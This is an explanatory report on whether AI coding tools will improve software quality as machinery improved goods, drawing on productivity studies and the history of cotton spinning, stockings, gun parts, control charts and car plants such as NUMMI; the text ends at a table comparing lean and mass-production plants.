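# Will AI Coding Tools Improve Software Quality as Machinery Improved Manufactured Goods? The Evidence on Speed and Defects

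## What quality and productivity mean in goods and in software

AI coding tools write and change software using large language models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reports that by 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted such a tool or wanted to. People who expect the tools to transform programming often compare them with industrial machinery, which made many goods cheaper and some of them better.

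The comparison with machinery contains two predictions. One is about productivity, the output a developer gets from a given amount of work. The other is that software quality will improve, or at least get no worse, as software takes less work to write. Either could hold without the other, and some of the disagreement about AI tools comes from people looking at different stages of the same work. A developer who finishes a feature in an afternoon has saved time, but a colleague who spends the next morning checking it may not have, and a customer who loses files cares little how quickly anyone wrote the code. "Better" also has at least two meanings, which writers on manufacturing separated decades ago.

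### Design and conformance

In *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?* (1984), David Garvin of Harvard Business School found that philosophers, economists, marketing scholars and operations managers had each studied quality in their own terms. He sorted their definitions into five approaches. The two that matter most here are the user-based approach, which defines quality as how well a product satisfies its users, and the manufacturing-based approach, which defines it as how closely a product matches its specification.

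Joseph Juran, whose 1951 handbook became the standard work of the quality movement, made a similar distinction. The Juran Institute's *What is Quality?* (1996) gives two meanings of quality: "product features", which let a firm charge more, and "freedom from deficiencies", which cuts the cost of scrap, repairs and warranty claims.

In this report, design quality means how well a product, as specified, serves its users. Conformance quality means how closely each unit matches its specification. A defect is a fault that makes a product or piece of code fail to do what it should. The Juran Institute uses two cars as examples. A Rolls-Royce with walnut veneers and fold-down tea tables has many features, while a basic import car that never rusts and rarely needs repair is free from deficiencies.

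Luxury is a slightly misleading guide to design quality because the best design depends on the job. *Competing on the Eight Dimensions of Quality* (Garvin, 1987) compares two power shovels that each move 60 cubic yards an hour. The one with the larger bucket can handle massive boulders, and the one with the smaller, faster bucket can do precision work.

Conformance is easier to define because an engineer can set a target and a permitted range for each part. But Garvin points out that two parts can pass inspection and still fit together badly if one is at the bottom of its range and the other is at the top.

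Barbara Kitchenham and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger applied Garvin's approaches to software in 1996. Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007) summarizes their user view as fitness for purpose and their manufacturing view as conformance to specification. *Defining quality* (2011), on Seth's Blog, illustrates conformance with the file-storage service Dropbox, which would be useless if it corrupted one file in a thousand, however clever its design.

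*Software Engineering Metrics* (Kaner and Bond, 2004) describes a design failure in Gutenberg, a word processor used on the Apple II in 1981. The command "LS" made the program scroll by sentences, so some users who were editing a sentence at a time typed "DS" to delete one. "DS" deleted the whole screen, which might hold equations that had taken hours to lay out, and there was no undo. The command worked exactly as the manual documented, so the program conformed perfectly even though its design served those users badly.

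Factory terms fit software imperfectly. Cars of the same model differ slightly, but every copy of a program is identical, so the "unit" that can miss its specification is the program itself or a single change to it. The specification may be only a few lines in a task list, and Kaner and Bond doubt that anyone could write a complete one at a reasonable cost. People disagree about whether writing code is more like manufacturing or design, and the answer affects how much the comparison with machinery can show.

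### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers of a backup service ask for a button that pauses uploads. Most software firms go from such a request to a working button in much the same way, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the main stages.

Someone on the team records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks, and the team agrees on what the button should do. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. While writing, the developer periodically saves a set of related changes, called a commit, with a short description. The system that stores the commits, usually Git, lets the team reverse any of them later.

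When the button seems to work, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that others must approve. On many teams this starts a set of automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Then, in code review, a colleague reads the change, may ask for revisions, and approves it. Merging adds the change to the main version of the code. Later the team packages that version as a release, which users can install.

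If the button turns out to lose files, the team can revert the change (undo it after acceptance) or, perhaps more often, fix the fault with another change. Code that developers alter or delete soon after writing it is called churn.

Design faults and conformance faults enter this route at different points. If the team misunderstood what customers wanted, the issue describes the wrong button, and the code can pass every test and still be wrong. If the issue is right but the code doesn't match it, tests and review have a fair chance of catching the fault.

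### Three generations of tools

The AI tools differ in how much of this route they cover. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, but the developer still decides on every line. GitHub, which runs the best-known site for sharing code, launched the first widely adopted one, Copilot, in June 2022, and competitors such as Cursor and Amazon CodeWhisperer followed within a year. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers also began pasting questions and code into chatbots, and by September 2023 some code editors had a chatbot built in.

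Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs tests and tries again, while the developer watches and approves or rejects its changes. Cursor, Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI all work this way.

An autonomous agent takes a task and returns a finished change. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and the agent starts a computer in the cloud, edits the code, runs tests and prepares a draft pull request for a person to review. The two kinds of agent have since become harder to tell apart, because Codex and Claude Code can work in either mode. Demirer and colleagues say the practical difference lies in how complex the task is and how closely the developer supervises.

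These changes also alter what older statistics mean. When people wrote all the code, a commit or pull request was evidence that a person had judged the work ready to save or share. An autonomous agent can produce both before anyone has looked at the code.

### The usual measures and their gaps

Researchers have about a dozen common ways to count output and faults. The first six in the table measure productivity, and the rest measure quality.

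| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Hours from the start of a piece of work to its end | Later repairs, and often the time of whoever checks the result |
| Lines of code | Text that developers or tools add | Whether the program needed the text |
| Commits | Saved sets of changes | Size: one developer's single commit is another's ten |
| Pull requests | Changes that developers submit or merge | Size, importance, and the reviewers' labour |
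| Tasks finished | Items that a team marks as done | Difficulty, since teams divide work differently |
| Releases | Versions that users can obtain | How much is new in each, and whether anyone uses it |
| Failed tests | Automated checks that the code does not pass | Faults for which nobody wrote a test |
| Reverts | Accepted changes that the team undoes | Faults that the team repairs in another way or has not noticed |
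| Churn | Recent code that developers soon alter or delete | The reason: planned revision looks the same as repair |
| Static warnings | Suspect patterns that a checking program finds without running the code | Whether the pattern causes harm, and whether the code does its job |
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Weaknesses that nobody has looked for |
| Incidents | Failures in service, such as an outage | Faults in code that few people use yet |

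Some of these gaps matter more with AI tools. Kaner and Bond list two standard ratios, programmer productivity (code size divided by programming time) and defect density (number of bugs divided by code size). Because code size is the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second, a tool that writes verbose code will improve both figures even if users get the same features and the same bugs.

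Time to failure, a common measure of reliability, has problems too, which Kaner and Bond examine word by word. A word processor might rarely fail for a professional secretary and often fail for an occasional typist, and the average describes neither of them. Two weeks between failures is appalling for someone who runs the program ten minutes a day and tolerable for someone who runs it around the clock. A page on InformIT, a technical publisher's site, explains that time to failure also differs from defect density, which measures defects in the code rather than failures in use. A defect in a part of the program that nobody runs causes no failures, but may start to when customers change their habits.

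Garvin notes that manufacturers usually measure conformance by defect rates in the factory and service calls afterwards. Both measures miss problems that rarely lead to repairs, such as misspelled labels and shoddy construction. The closest equivalent in software is poor maintainability, which means the code works today but someone else will struggle to change it without breaking it.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and finds that correctness was the most frequent measure of quality, followed by security. The studies that covered maintainability mostly inferred it from static warnings and similar signs, and seldom observed anyone maintaining the code. Design quality received even less attention. Almost every quality measure in the table concerns conformance. Demirer and colleagues follow software to app stores, but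 they can judge its quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

### Why the studies are hard to add up

To measure the effect of AI tools, a study must compare work done with them to work done without them. A randomised trial assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance, so any differences between the groups beforehand should also be due to chance. A difference-in-differences study compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters or later adopters over the same period. A confidence interval, usually set at 95%, is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes both losses and gains, the direction of the effect is uncertain.

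Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund reviewed the productivity research. They screened thousands of titles, kept 45 papers from 2023 onwards that involved human developers, and recorded every "marker", their term for any way of assessing productivity or something close to it. They found 187 different markers, and the typical study used five.

Even markers with the same name often differ. Some studies timed tasks, and others asked developers to estimate the time saved, rate it on a scale or talk about it in an interview. The time until a colleague approves a pull request is similar to the time until the team merges it, but the two can differ by days if an approved change waits to be merged. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could usually compare the direction of results but not their size, and they calculated no average effect.

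They counted the direction of 167 results from the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly. About 63% were positive, 23% neutral, 10% negative and the rest mixed. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive more often (71%) than those based on objective measures (55%). Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since a developer who disagrees with "my productivity has improved" could mean that it stayed the same or got worse.

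A tally like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and a "neutral" result can come from too few participants or from a tool that makes no difference. Some papers also contribute several results, so the reviewers call their statistical tests exploratory.

In the tally, almost all the results about time were positive, with the main exceptions being time to approval and time to merging. Five of the eight results about the tools themselves were negative, mostly because developers complained of wrong or invented code. A developer can report saving time and still complain about the tool, which partly explains why enthusiasts and sceptics can each cite developers' experience. Of the 16 results on code quality, three were negative and many were neutral.

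Most of this research is also short-term. Of the 45 papers, 34 observed or questioned developers only once and six followed them over a long period. A study that ends with the task can measure how long the code took to write, but not whether anyone later reverted or rewrote it.

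## How machines changed the quality of goods, 1770 to 1920

The history of machinery only partly supports the premise that machines made goods better. By 1920 they had improved many products, but in some trades they at first made goods cheaper and worse. The best handmade muslin was still better than machine-made muslin almost a century after the major spinning inventions.

### Cost and quality on one chart

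Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, argues in The Roots of Progress' *Did the Industrial Revolution decrease costs or increase quality?* that automation made goods better as well as cheaper, though the familiar story mentions only the lower cost. He imagines a chart of cost against quality, with a dot for each way of making a product. Nobody has a reason to use a process if another gives better quality for less money, and the remaining processes form the "efficient frontier". A maker on the frontier has to pay more to get better goods, while a maker behind it can improve both cost and quality at once. In Crawford's account, a new machine moves the frontier, and makers and buyers then choose where on it they want to be. Someone who can now buy the same thread at half the price may keep the money or switch to finer thread.

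He also claims that machines raise consistency as well as average quality. Hand work varies with the worker's skill and attention, while a machine repeats one motion. In the terms used here, finer thread is a gain in design quality, and more uniform thread is a gain in conformance quality.

On the railways, a cheaper way of making steel led to better rails. Early companies laid wrought iron rails because cast iron was brittle and might crack under a train. Heavy traffic wore out the wrought iron so fast that crews had to replace it every few months on some stretches. Steel was tough without being brittle, but it cost too much until the Bessemer process made it cheap to produce. Steel rails lasted for years. Steelmakers' costs fell, railways got better rails, and passengers paid lower fares because the companies spent less on track. Similarly, a firm that gets code more cheaply might cut its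 budget, or it might spend the savings on testing that it used to skip.

Crawford's essay illustrates its argument but offers little basis for measurement. He labels his charts as conceptual, and the only figures behind them are prices for cotton thread. Whether quality rose, and for whom, depended on the trade.

### Cotton

In the 1740s, British spinners had trouble making cotton yarn good enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads that the loom strains, so most British "cottons" had a linen warp. Indian artisans had long made finer cloth entirely of cotton, and British shoppers wanted it. In *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835*, an extract from an early history of the trade, Baines wrote that the industry could never have become important without some way to get both more and better yarn from the same labour.

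James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person spin many threads at once, but its yarn was soft and suited only to the weft. Richard Arkwright's water-frame of 1769 spun a tight yarn for the warp. Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, could spin both kinds, coarse or fine. The economic historian Alka Raman, in her thesis *Learning from the muse* (2021), credits the water-frame with making all-cotton cloth possible in Britain and the mule with making fine all-cotton cloth possible. Styles, in *Re-fashioning Industrial Revolution*, quotes a Bedfordshire gentlewoman who asked a friend in 1776 for one of the new all-cotton prints because it was much lighter than the mixed cloth and had livelier colours.

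Raman also counted the threads per inch in surviving British cloth under a microscope. *How Indian cottons steered British industrialisation* (2020) reports that the count rose by 60% between 1747 and 1782 and by another 24% by 1816, so it almost doubled. Evenness is also visible under the microscope. In *From Hand to Machine Interview*, Raman, Parthasarathi and colleagues discuss two fabrics that belonged to Barbara Johnson, a middle-class Englishwoman. The one from 1746 has 115 threads per inch and a coarse, very uneven weft. The one from 1768 has 141 and is more uniform, and Raman thinks a jenny may have spun the yarn. An all-cotton muslin of 1814 from Johnson's album has only 130, so single samples, and thread count by itself, are weak evidence of quality.

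Part of the improvement in cotton yarn came from measurement, before the machines. Spinners graded yarn by its "count", the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh a pound, so finer yarn has a higher count. In the records of Lancashire manufacturers, the average count of weft rose from about 7 in the late seventeenth century to over 15 by the late 1760s, when nearly everyone still spun by hand. Employers used long-fibred cotton from the West Indies, paid more per pound for finer yarn, and checked the fineness on reels of a standard size. In Normandy, where reels varied in size, manufacturers struggled to get the yarn they needed. Handmade cloth was not always honestly made, though. When raw cotton became expensive in the mid-eighteenth century, makers of checks and stripes put in more of the cheaper linen, as Styles describes.

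Machines took a long time to match the best handmade goods, if they ever did. In 1866 John Forbes Watson, an official at the India Museum in London, took two of the best Indian muslins and two of the best from Britain and France, all from the exhibitions of 1851 and 1862, and tested them to destruction. The Indian cloth was finer and stronger, as Raman (2022) recounts in *Indian Cotton Textiles and British Industrialisation*. Four pieces are a small sample, but each side had chosen them to show its best work. Raman found the same difference in fineness in every category of cotton she examined.

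British manufacturers conquered world markets anyway. Raman says in the interview that this was because their cloth was good enough, and cheap enough that customers could afford to replace it. Machines had greatly improved the quality available at a given price for ordinary and fairly fine yarn. In the price series that Crawford uses, the finest of three grades of thread fell most in price, because fine thread had taken hand spinners so much longer to make. Machines had brought little improvement for the kind of muslin that Forbes Watson called "woven air".

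Later machines did not always raise quality either. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) studied 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835. They cite an 1832 mill manager's manual, according to which demand for fine cottons first favoured the mule, and the spread of the power loom then encouraged coarser cloth. They also argue that most of the growth in spinning productivity came after the famous inventions, as engineers made the machines larger and faster and reduced the number of workers needed to run them. Mules made up about 1% of machine spindles in 1784 and about 90% in 1811. The 1811 figure comes from a survey by Crompton, who had a reason to count generously because he was asking Parliament for compensation for his invention, but other evidence also points to a rapid change.

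### Stockings

Some of the machines that the Luddites broke in Nottinghamshire from 1811 were stocking frames, a type of hand-operated knitting machine that William Lee had invented in 1589. The dispute was partly about pay and partly about a new way of using the frame.

Knitters traditionally made "fully fashioned" stockings by adding and dropping stitches as they worked, which gave the fabric the shape of a leg and firm edges to sew together. On a wide frame, a knitter could instead make a broad flat sheet, which was cut into several leg-shaped pieces and stitched up. Cutting knitted fabric severs its loops, so the edges of these "cut-ups" could unravel and the seams could give way. A cut-up might pass for a good stocking in the shop but fail after some wear. In one song, Luddites demanded "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price", combining complaints about quality and price.

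Lord Byron raised the subject in his first speech in the House of Lords, on 27 February 1812, opposing a bill to punish frame-breaking with death. According to Hansard, he said that one type of frame let a single man do the work of many, and that the product was "inferior in quality" and unsaleable at home. He said merchants hurried it out for export and the trade called it "Spider work". He may have meant cut-ups or a related kind of cheap knitting. Byron was pleading for the knitters and offered no measurements. The replies concerned employment: the Lord Chancellor said that all improvements in machinery worked to the knitters' advantage, and the Earl of Lauderdale agreed, expecting more demand for labour.

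The machine in this episode could make good stockings or bad ones, and employers found the bad ones profitable. Only in 1864, half a century after the attacks, did William Cotton patent a machine that knitted several pieces at a time and shaped them as it worked. Crawford's frontier fits this case awkwardly, because cheap hose gave a new choice to buyers who knew what it was but was a plain loss for those who mistook it for the better kind. The problem is worse in software, since hardly any customers can inspect the code they pay for.

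### Gun parts

A gunsmith of 1800 made the lock of a musket, its firing mechanism, by filing each piece until it fitted the others in that gun. The trigger from one musket might not fit another. Hand-fitting was tolerable in a clock, which could go back to a shop for repair, but it was a serious nuisance in a musket on campaign. Crawford mentions that in 1811 the British Army had 200,000 useless muskets waiting for repair.

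Craftsmen could already make interchangeable parts by hand. They compared each part with a model, filed it, compared it again, and threw it away if they had filed too much. This was so expensive that few customers wanted such parts. The United States government did, because it hoped to repair guns in the field with spare parts. Eli Whitney won a contract for 10,000 muskets in 1798 and promoted the idea of uniform parts, but in surviving examples the parts don't interchange. Others did the harder work of making parts uniform, including John Hall, who made rifles at the government armoury at Harpers Ferry, and the staff of the armoury at Springfield.

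Over the next few decades, the armourers developed roughly the following method. They first made a model gun with great care and kept it as the reference. From it they made gauges, which are hardened steel plugs, slots and templates for checking dimensions. Later practice often used plugs in pairs, so that the smaller would fit into a good hole and the larger would not. They then built fixtures, which are clamps that hold each part in the same position, and jigs, which also guide the cutting tool. A worker put a rough forging in the first fixture, ran the machine, and passed the part on to the next. Workers and inspectors checked the result with the gauges, and a part that failed was filed further or scrapped. After these checks, an assembler could use any trigger from the box.

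Every time a worker clamps a part in a fixture, its position is slightly off. If each cut is positioned from the edge left by the last one, the errors can add up, and five operations that are each off by a hundredth of an inch could leave the last one off by a twentieth. Hall located every operation from a single reference point on the part, so the errors did not add up. In 1826–27 a board of examiners took apart a hundred of his rifles, mixed up the pieces and reassembled them on new stocks. Springfield achieved interchangeability in large numbers only in the 1840s, about half a century after Whitney's contract.

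The uniform guns almost certainly cost more to make at first. David Hounshell concluded in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) that Springfield's interchangeable arms cost more to make than guns made in the traditional way. Crawford describes machine tools as a direct saving for the army, but that is a different comparison. Machine tools made interchangeable parts more cheaply than workers could by filing the same parts by hand to a model. A musket whose parts fitted only each other was still the cheapest gun to make, though not the cheapest to keep in service.

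Private firms, which had no government funding, were slow to adopt interchangeable parts. Singer became the largest maker of sewing machines while its workers were still filing parts to fit. Manufacturers later began to pay for precision because parts that fit without filing are much faster to assemble. After about a century, the precision that the army had paid extra for had become a way to cut costs. Ford's car factory relied on it when it introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, because filing parts to fit would have held up the line.

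### The Hand and Machine Labor Study

It is unclear how typical these cases were. The nearest thing to a general survey is a report that the US Congress ordered in 1894 and the Department of Labor published in 1899. Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, sent agents to record every operation in making 672 precisely described products, 626 of them manufactures, once by "machine" methods and once by "hand". The two volumes ran to almost 1,600 pages, and Wright's staff could not add up the results. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) digitised the tables and added up the results.

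For each product, the agents matched operations in the hand shop with the factory operations that did equivalent work, and scaled the times to the same quantity of goods. Atack and colleagues excluded hand shops that used any water or steam power, leaving 4,405 matched operations or groups of operations. On average, the factory needed 17.2% of the hand shop's labour time, which made its labour nearly six times as productive.

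Steam and water power explained only part of the time saved. About 55% of the matched factory operations used either. Within a given product, power cut the time for an operation by about a further 65%, which accounts for roughly a third of the total gain. That estimate may be too high, because owners probably put power where they expected it to save most time. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues listed the verbs that described the hand operations, such as "cutting" or "overseeing". A member of their team who knew the history of technology then sorted the verbs, without consulting the study, by whether anyone could have mechanised such work by the end of the century. The sorting helps to predict which operations got power, and it should have no other connection with the time saved. When the estimate used only the differences in power use that the sorting predicted, the share of the gain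 due to power fell to about a quarter.

Much of the rest seems to come from organisation. Factories split the work into more steps and gave each worker fewer of them. This division of labour is associated with about 16% of the gain, and high-volume production with about another 2%, though both figures are correlations. Still, a new tool in an unchanged workplace should not be expected to produce a sixfold gain.

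The study contains some evidence on quality but is a poor guide to it. Wright's staff knew that many people thought factory goods inferior, and they went to great lengths to find factory products that were not, because a comparison of labour times means little if one article is shoddier. But this filtered out the bad factory goods before the comparison began, so a cut-up stocking would probably not have been included. In the published comments, government agents judged the machine-made article better for 63.2% of the matched operations and the hand-made one better for 5.6%, and saw no difference for the rest. These ratings are opinions, and the percentages are shares of operations, so a product with many steps counts for more than a simple one. The hand records were also, on average, 27 years older than the factory records, and the agents had instructions to compare the most advanced factories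 with the "most old fashioned and primitive" hand methods (quoted in Atack, Margo and Rhode, *De-skilling*, 2023).

The comparison of matched operations leaves out 3,275 factory operations that had no equivalent in the hand shop and 329 hand operations that the factory had dropped. Many of the new operations involved supplying power. Others were inspection and supervision, which became necessary because each article passed through many hands. On average, the added operations took more time than the dropped ones, so the sixfold figure somewhat overstates the factory's advantage. For a dozen garden rakes, one maker needed 2 minutes and 24 seconds of labour to cut the iron, and 24 minutes to inspect the rakes and oversee the shop. In *Mechanization Takes Command* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Atack and colleagues put inspecting, fitting and finishing among the jobs that nobody could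 mechanise in the nineteenth century, because they called for judgement.

### Ruskin, Morris and the ordinary buyer

John Ruskin, the English art critic and one of the best-known critics of machine-made goods, conceded that modern goods had better conformance quality but denied that this mattered much. In the second volume of *The Stones of Venice* (1853), he compared modern English glass, which was clear, true in form and accurately cut, with old Venetian glass, which was "muddy, inaccurate in all its forms, and clumsily cut". He preferred the Venetian glass because its maker had invented a new design for almost every piece. Ruskin objected to the sameness of modern goods and to what making them did to the worker. He argued that an employer who demands a perfect finish has to turn the worker into a tool, and that people who do one tiny operation all day lose the chance to think.

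Ruskin was at least partly right about factory work. Atack and colleagues found in *De-skilling* that in 36% of the matched operations, less skilled workers did a larger share of the labour in the factory than in the hand shop. Powered machinery explained only 7 to 15% of this shift. The division of labour explained more, which fits Ruskin's complaint quite well.

In the lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1884), the designer and socialist William Morris argued that production for profit created luxuries nobody needed and poor substitutes for decent food, clothes and housing, which working people had to buy because they could afford nothing else. Morris objected to the kind of trade that had sold cut-up stockings, but did not want to abolish machines, and thought they should take over dull and unpleasant work.

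Defenders of machine-made goods usually reply that most people had previously owned worse goods or none, and this argument is strong for cotton. A family that had worn heavy or mixed cloth, or had spun and sewn its own, could now buy something light and washable and could afford to replace it. Comparisons also tend to make hand work look better than it usually was, because museums and collectors keep the best pieces, and few people ever wore muslin like the cloth that Forbes Watson tested. Morris's own firm sold beautiful hand-made furnishings that hardly any working household could buy, which troubled him. But the argument doesn't apply to customers whose new stockings were worse than their old pair, and it doesn't address Ruskin's point about the worker.

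### Where the improvements came from

Machinery raised quality in several separate ways, and some of them did not strictly need a machine.

- Repeatability came from the mechanism itself. A mule drew out and twisted yarn through the movement of its carriage, so the thread depended less on the spinner's fingers. The drawback is that a badly set machine repeats its fault until somebody notices. Software firms already make perfect copies, so they have little to gain here.
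- Gauging replaced an opinion about a part with a check that almost anyone could apply. Lancashire employers had a version of it before the jenny. It costs labour, as Charles Babbage observed of checking in general in 1832, and factories found cheaper ways to do it after 1920, with statistical sampling and eventually robots.
- Better materials improved a product even when its makers changed little else. Steel did this for rails, and long-fibred cotton did it for hand-spun yarn.
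- Redesign for the machine produced articles that hand workers would have had no reason to invent. Michael Thonet's café chair of 1859 consisted of six pieces of wood, most of them bent with steam, and a handful of screws. It was light, strong and cheap, and it owed little to the joiner's chairs that it displaced.

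## Quality control and automation in factories since 1920

Gauges let a factory reject a bad part only after making it. This was expensive in large volumes, because inspectors had to check every piece and a machine out of adjustment could fill a bin with scrap before anyone noticed. After 1920 manufacturers found ways to detect problems sooner, first with statistics and later by reorganising the assembly line. From the 1960s they could also use robots. The evidence on how these methods worked together is better than the surviving evidence on cotton or stockings, particularly for cars, because researchers measured both labour hours and defects at dozens of car plants.

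### Shewhart's control chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, drew the first control chart in 1924. Every process varies a little, and the chart helps a worker decide whether the latest variation is normal or a sign that something has changed.

SQC Online's *About Control Charts* uses a process with a target weight of 100 grams and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of one item from the average) of 5 grams. Suppose the process is a machine that fills packets. At regular intervals a worker weighs ten packets and plots their average on a chart. Averages vary less than single packets because heavy and light ones partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of an average of ten is 5 divided by the square root of 10, or 1.58 grams. The chart's centre line is at 100 grams, and its limits are three of these smaller standard deviations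 either side, at 95.26 and 104.74 grams. The worker leaves the machine alone unless a point falls outside the limits, and then looks for a cause, such as a worn part or a new batch of material.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise between missing real changes and raising false alarms, as JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* explains. If the weights follow a bell curve, a machine that hasn't changed will still put about 27 points in 10,000 outside the limits. A plant that samples every hour, day and night, would get a false alarm about once a fortnight. With limits at two standard deviations it would get one almost every day, and workers would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. But with the wider limits, small changes take longer to show up on the chart. If the average weight rises to 101 grams, only about one sample in 110 falls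 outside the limits, compared with more than half if it rises to 105.

A process that stays within its limits is "in control", but it can still make bad parts, because the limits come from the process's own variation and the specification comes from what the customer needs. Suppose a contract requires every packet to weigh between 95 and 105 grams. The machine in the example could be in control and still get about 32% of packets wrong, because the contract allows only one standard deviation either side. The chart wouldn't reveal this, since almost all the averages of ten packets would lie between 95 and 105 grams.

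Operators cannot fix this by trying harder. An operator who resets the machine after each packet, to cancel that packet's error, raises the standard deviation from 5 grams to about 7, because each new packet then has its own random error plus the correction for the last one. Reducing the variation takes a better machine, better material or a different method, and usually only managers can approve those. A faster machine with the same variation would produce more bad packets per hour.

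Automated software tests are closer to the gauge than to the chart, since each one gives a simple pass or fail.

### Two ways to run a car plant

Statistics could show that a process had changed, but someone still had to stop and find out why, and the usual American car plant discouraged this. A 1993 account from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago describes how a worker who fits wheels all day may ignore a visible flaw from earlier on the line because checking is someone else's job. The flawed car continues to the end of the line, where it waits for repair. Large stocks of parts kept the line moving when a machine broke or a delivery was late.

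Toyota organised its plants differently, and Cusumano, in *Manufacturing Innovation*, dates its lead in productivity over American carmakers to the 1960s. Researchers later called its approach "lean production". MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, explain that stocks cost money and hide problems. A plant with two weeks of spare parts can tolerate a bad batch, while one with two hours of parts has to find the cause. This works only if workers can diagnose faults, so lean plants trained them in statistical methods, including control charts, and rotated them between jobs. Workers could also pull a cord to call for help or stop the line. According to Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, a stopped line could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit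 on a popular model, so managers had to trust workers' judgement and workers had to trust that nobody would punish them for using it.

John Krafcik, who had been a quality engineer at a Toyota-run plant in California, began comparing car plants in 1986 for the International Motor Vehicle Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To make the plants comparable, he counted the labour of both office staff and line workers, but only on tasks that nearly every assembly plant performs. He then adjusted for the size of the car, its optional equipment and absenteeism. The later, larger surveys took their defect data from questionnaires that the market research firm J.D. Power sent to new owners after about three months. The researchers kept only faults that an assembly plant can cause, such as poor paint or water leaks, and dropped faults in engines and gearboxes. The result measures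 conformance quality, or how closely the cars matched their design, except where the design itself caused trouble in assembly.

In 1986, General Motors' plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 adjusted hours to assemble a car, and its cars had 130 assembly defects per 100. Toyota's Takaoka plant needed 16 hours and had 45 defects per 100 cars. These results contradicted the usual belief that manufacturers had to trade off speed against quality.

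### The same workers under new management

NUMMI, the plant where Krafcik had worked, was a joint venture of General Motors (GM) and Toyota in Fremont, California. GM had closed its Fremont plant in 1982, when about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day and the union had more than 700 unresolved complaints. Toyota ran the new plant from 1984, and about 85% of the workers it hired had worked at the old one. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports Krafcik's comparison of the old and new plants with Framingham and Takaoka.

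| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted hours per car | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Consumer reliability rating (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

Adler prints Fremont's total as 48.5, but its two parts add up to 29.1. His figure for Takaoka is also two hours higher than the one Helper and Henderson give, a difference too small to matter here.

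Technology can't explain the improvement, since GM's senior manager at NUMMI estimated that the plant was 10 to 20% less automated than GM's typical compact-car plant. Work was more tightly regulated than before. Teams of workers wrote detailed instructions for each job, followed them to the second, and revised them when someone found a better way. The company promised not to lay people off except in an emergency, so workers could suggest ways to save labour without putting colleagues out of work.

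Other explanations are partly convincing. Toyota had already worked out how to build the car, and it designed cars that were easy to assemble. Applicants went through three days of tests. Many of them had been out of work for two years, and some told Adler that they still feared another closure. Everyone agreed that they worked harder than they had under GM. But the union's bargaining chairman argued that frightened workers at other reopened plants had never produced such results when management stayed the same. The plant also kept up its performance for years, apart from a lapse in 1990, when problems reported by owners rose to 145 per 100 cars from 117 in 1989. That was slightly worse than the industry average, and the figure fell back to 117 a year later. Adler connects the rise with a new model, the Prizm, which used parts from several new suppliers.

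GM found NUMMI hard to copy. Helper and Henderson repeat a consultant's story about a manager whose superior told him to photograph every square inch of the plant and reproduce it. GM's Van Nuys plant introduced some of NUMMI's methods, improved much less, and soon closed. According to Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), an internal GM document already attributed NUMMI's success to management beliefs and very little of it to tools.

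### General Motors' robots

Between 1980 and 1985, GM spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, by Armstrong and Shah, describes one of the projects, a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with a planned 4,000 robots.

The best-known result was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*, a course project based on press reports. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) repeats the car analyst Maryann Keller's observations of robots painting each other, technicians holding up the line for hours while they fixed software, and computers sending the wrong body parts to cars. The monitoring equipment also generated more data than workers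 could read in time to adjust the robots, according to the course project's *Results* page. The plant manager recalled that removing the unproved and misapplied technology was enough to improve production. By 1991 the plant was on the magazine's list of best plants.

Hamtramck combined several mistakes, and people will repeat a story about robots painting each other whether or not it is typical. MacDuffie and Krafcik provide a better test. They grouped the plants in their survey by whether each had more or less automation than average and whether it was closer to mass or lean production. The lean score combined the size of a plant's stocks and repair areas with its training, teamwork and pay policies.

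| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

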